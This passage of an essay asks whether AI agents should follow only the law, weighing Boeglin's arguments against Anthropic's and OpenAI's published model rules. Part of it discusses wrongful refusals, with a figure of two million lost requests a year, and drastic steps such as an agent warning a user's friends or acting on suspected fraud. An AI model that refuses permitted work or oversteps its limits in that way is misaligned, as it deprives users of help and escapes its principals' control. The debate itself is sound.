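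Legal limits are also less predictable than they seem. Boeglin points out that the United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions, and nobody could obey them all. He suggests that agents could focus on avoiding serious risks of breaking laws that carry meaningful penalties and that officials regularly enforce. This is practical, but an agent's limits could then change whenever enforcement budgets change. Moral rules can be fairly predictable if a developer publishes them with examples. For instance, a rule against inventing facts about a real person to turn a friend against him is easier to apply than much of tax law.

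### What the law leaves to people

Suppose a man is angry with the thirty guests who missed his wedding and starts writing each of them a cruel letter. He may well give up after the third because he is tired or ashamed. Most such letters can go unpunished without much harm, partly because people rarely write thirty of them, but an AI agent bound only by law would finish all thirty in a minute.

Organisations are similarly limited by what their staff are willing to do. A gym chain might want its staff to tell every member who cancels that they will end up fat and lonely, which is probably legal in most US states. Some employees would soften the words and others would quit, but an AI agent bound only by law would deliver the message unchanged to 5,000 people.

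Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, raises the same worry on a much larger scale. People who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and some refused. AI systems could do the same work without refusing. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" such a seizure needs, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

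Some critics think the law is too flawed to guide AI. Boeglin replies that legislators should then reform it for everyone, and that it isn't clear why AI should follow different rules from the ones people impose on themselves. But people also answer to their consciences, families and colleagues, so an agent bound only by law would follow looser rules than almost any human does.

Human conscience is unreliable. Some gym employees would gladly deliver the insult, and a well-trained agent might treat customers better than they do. That possibility is a reason to train the agent to follow more than the law.

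### The power of a few companies

The best reply in favor of binding agents only by law is that one printer's refusal is very different from a refusal by the few companies whose agents most people use. Suppose three companies' agents handle most people's letters, payments and shopping, and all three refuse to buy hunting ammunition because their developers think it is wrong to kill animals for sport. Hunting would still be legal, but if most shops took orders mainly through agents, hunters might find ammunition almost as hard to buy as if a legislature had banned it. They would have had no vote on the rule and could not appeal to a court against it.

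Several reasons for the state to hold back therefore apply to these companies too. Their mistakes affect many people at once. If 200 million users each make one morally doubtful request a year, and agents wrongly refuse 1% of those requests, two million people a year lose help they should have had. Vague rules can also hide bias. An agent trained to refuse "degrading" jokes might write one about Baptists and refuse the same joke about Muslims. Adults also have an interest in making their own decisions, including some bad ones.

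OpenAI's models follow a public rulebook called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI doesn't want the models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

This objection is a good reason for developers to refuse few lawful requests, but not a reason to refuse none. It is strongest when many reasonable people disagree, as they do about hunting, and when the user can't easily act without an agent. Neither is true of the flatmate's lie. The kind of help matters too. An agent that pays a user's electricity bill is much like a telephone company, which should connect lawful calls without judging them. An agent that composes a lie is more like a speechwriter, and few people think speechwriters must write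 anything legal that a client wants.

Developers can also make their power less dangerous by publishing their rules, telling users plainly when an agent is refusing, and letting them complain to a human. Competition helps too, since a hunter can switch to another agent unless developers all adopt the same rule.

An AI agent bound only by law would give power to whoever controls the law. If a government legalised the surveillance of its critics, such agents would be ready to carry it out, which was part of Anthropic's worry about "all lawful uses". Anthropic notes that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power and that future laws could make them more likely. It therefore doesn't want Claude's support for checks and balances to depend on whether the law requires them.

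### Committing, helping and preventing

A developer exercises much more power if its agent tries to prevent wrongs than if it merely declines to take part in them. Priya's flatmate might ask an agent for different kinds of help:

- He gives it access to his account and asks it to answer Priya's questions about the party. The agent would be lying to her itself, so it has the strongest reason to refuse.
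- He asks for a draft. The agent would be helping him lie, and it should refuse because he has said what the draft is for.
- He asks for nothing more after the agent refuses, but it could still warn Priya. It should not normally do so. It would be exposing a private conversation, and he may never send the message.

A user can get around a refusal more easily than he can escape an agent that contacts his friends. People might also hide their worst impulses from such an agent, as patients might from a therapist who may have to warn someone.

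Similarly, Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard when Claude acts on its own initiative than when someone has asked it to act. It also treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that someone else freely causes with Claude's help. By the same reasoning, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who later breaks in, though both may have done wrong.

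Anthropic is cautious about Claude intervening even when the wrong is a serious crime. If Claude discovers evidence that a company using it is running a huge fraud, Anthropic would generally have it raise concerns or stop working rather than do something more drastic. There may be an innocent explanation that Claude doesn't know, or someone may have invented the evidence to provoke it. Claude could also make the same mistake in many conversations at once. The case for caution is even stronger when the wrong is lawful, because the authorities would have no power to act on a report.

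### Three ways to proceed where the law runs out

Boeglin describes three ways for an AI system to decide what to do when the law gives no express answer: look for the law's underlying principles, apply an ethical theory, or leave the decision to a particular person. The flatmate's request for a draft is a good test of each.

Boeglin illustrates the search for underlying principles with the US ban on sexualised material showing anyone under 18. Courts need an exact age, but the law may also be meant to tell the public that it is wrong to sexualise very young people. An agent that read it this way could refuse to make such material showing someone who turned 18 yesterday. This approach has some support in legal philosophy, since Ronald Dworkin argued that judges should interpret the law according to the moral principles that best justify it.

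The search gives an unclear answer about the draft. The laws on fraud, defamation and undue influence all suggest that people shouldn't use deceit to control others' choices or damage their reputations, so an agent could conclude that the lie goes against the spirit of the law. But it could also conclude that fraud law requires financial loss because courts should stay out of friendships. To choose between these readings, the agent has to make a moral judgement about which principle is better. In a country whose laws rest on cruel principles, an agent using this method could also behave worse than one that merely obeyed the rules.

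Ethical theories can give definite answers, but the answer depends on the theory. A Kantian agent would refuse to help. A crude utilitarian agent might write the lie if it thought that Priya and Tom were drifting apart anyway and that nobody would find out. A more careful one would consider what happens if agents write such lies for everyone who asks, and would probably refuse. Boeglin doesn't choose a theory, and a company that imposed one on millions of users would be especially open to the objection about its power. The company would do better to rely on judgements shared by people with different theories, for example that it is wrong to break up a friendship with an invented story.

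Leaving the decision to the principal makes sense when, for example, a woman asks an agent to invest her savings, because she should decide whether to avoid arms companies. But it works badly for the draft, because the principal is the flatmate and he has already decided to lie. Boeglin says the principal could instead be the developer or the company offering the assistant. Either might forbid the lie, but the agent would still be following a company's values. He also suggests asking a human in real time, but the flatmate is the only human in this conversation.

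Boeglin accepts that the law's incompleteness would be a strong objection if AI systems acted independently, but he is less worried because he expects nearly all of them to act as someone's agent for the foreseeable future. This is much less reassuring about lawful wrongs, where the danger often comes from the person giving the instructions, than about the risk that an AI system will pursue strange goals of its own.

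A sensible agent would probably combine these approaches. It would let users decide how to live their own lives, rely on widely shared moral judgements when a user wants to wrong someone else, and treat the law as useful but incomplete evidence of those judgements.

### How legality affects moral judgment

People don't keep law and morality entirely separate. In "Law's Halo and the Moral Machine" (2019), the legal scholar Bert Huang studied how people judge a driverless car that sacrifices its passenger to save a larger number of people. He found evidence that the legal status of the choice can influence whether people think it is moral, even though the same people live or die either way.

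Boeglin cites this finding in his case for using law to guide AI. He suggests that users may accept a refusal more readily for a legal reason than for a purely ethical one. That is plausible, but the law's influence could also do harm. If a man asks whether he may read his girlfriend's diary and an assistant replies only that it isn't a crime, he may take this as permission. An assistant should therefore answer the legal and moral questions separately when both matter. However, a dilemma about a fatal car crash is very different from a question about a diary, and the law may influence people less when they already have firm views.

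Legality can also be a good reason to change one's mind. Someone who learns that a legislature banned a pesticide after years of hearings has learned something about the pesticide. She learns much less about whether it is wrong to read a partner's diary from the fact that no legislature has banned it.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to take care when people want help with things that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society". Claude should consider how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented, and whether the user could easily get the same help elsewhere. An article in Lawfare counts seven absolute prohibitions in the document and at least fourteen values that Claude must weigh against one another.

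Claude can weigh them by imagining everyone who might send the same message. Of 1,000 people who ask for a polite excuse to miss a dinner, nearly all just want a quiet evening, so Claude should write the excuse. Helping is harder to justify when the user states a purpose like the flatmate's. Claude's honesty rules forbid even white lies, but they cover only what Claude itself asserts. They would stop Claude from lying to Priya in a conversation, but a draft for the flatmate falls under the more flexible guidance on harm.

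Anthropic admits that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable. It also asks Claude to be careful with contentious requests that could embarrass the company. A business has reasons to care about embarrassment, but it is a poor guide to what is wrong, and avoiding it could lead a model to refuse to help with a decent but unpopular cause.

OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025) lists preventing serious harm to users and others among the company's goals. Users can't override the hard rules, which mostly forbid things that could contribute to catastrophes or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order of authority among instructions. Most other rules are defaults that a user or developer can change. For example, the model should generally insult a user who asks it to for fun, despite a default against abuse.

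OpenAI's example of a lawful but harmful request is a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first demands an ethical justification. This is reasonable for tobacco, which legislators have regulated in detail and adults choose to buy, but it is a poor guide to the flatmate's request, because Priya has agreed to nothing. OpenAI's summary of its hard rules doesn't mention lies of this kind. When the rules are ambiguous, the model should consult the company's broader goals, so the answer may depend on whether losing a friend counts as serious harm.

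The rules xAI published for Grok came closer to relying on law alone. Safety instructions from 2025 told the model not to assist users who were clearly trying to commit crimes, and said it had no restrictions on offensive content unless other instructions imposed some. A model that followed only these instructions would refuse to help the flatmate forge a cheque but would probably write his lie. xAI set a higher standard for its users than these instructions set for the model, since a separate policy asked users not to harm people.

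Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models sometimes depart from their written rules. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible. It reported that newer models complied more often, although part of the improvement came from judging older models by more recent rules. The tests measure whether a model follows OpenAI's rules, not whether it can tell "illegal" from "wrong".

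A direct test of that would change the law and keep everything else the same. For example, researchers could ask a model about the cruel message to Dana, once with everyone in Ohio and once with everyone in Germany. Its answer about legality should change, because Germany punishes insults, but its answer about whether the message is wrong should stay almost the same, because being mocked for her weight would hurt Dana just as much in Ohio. Researchers could then ask the model to write the message in both places, because a model may call something wrong and help with it anyway.
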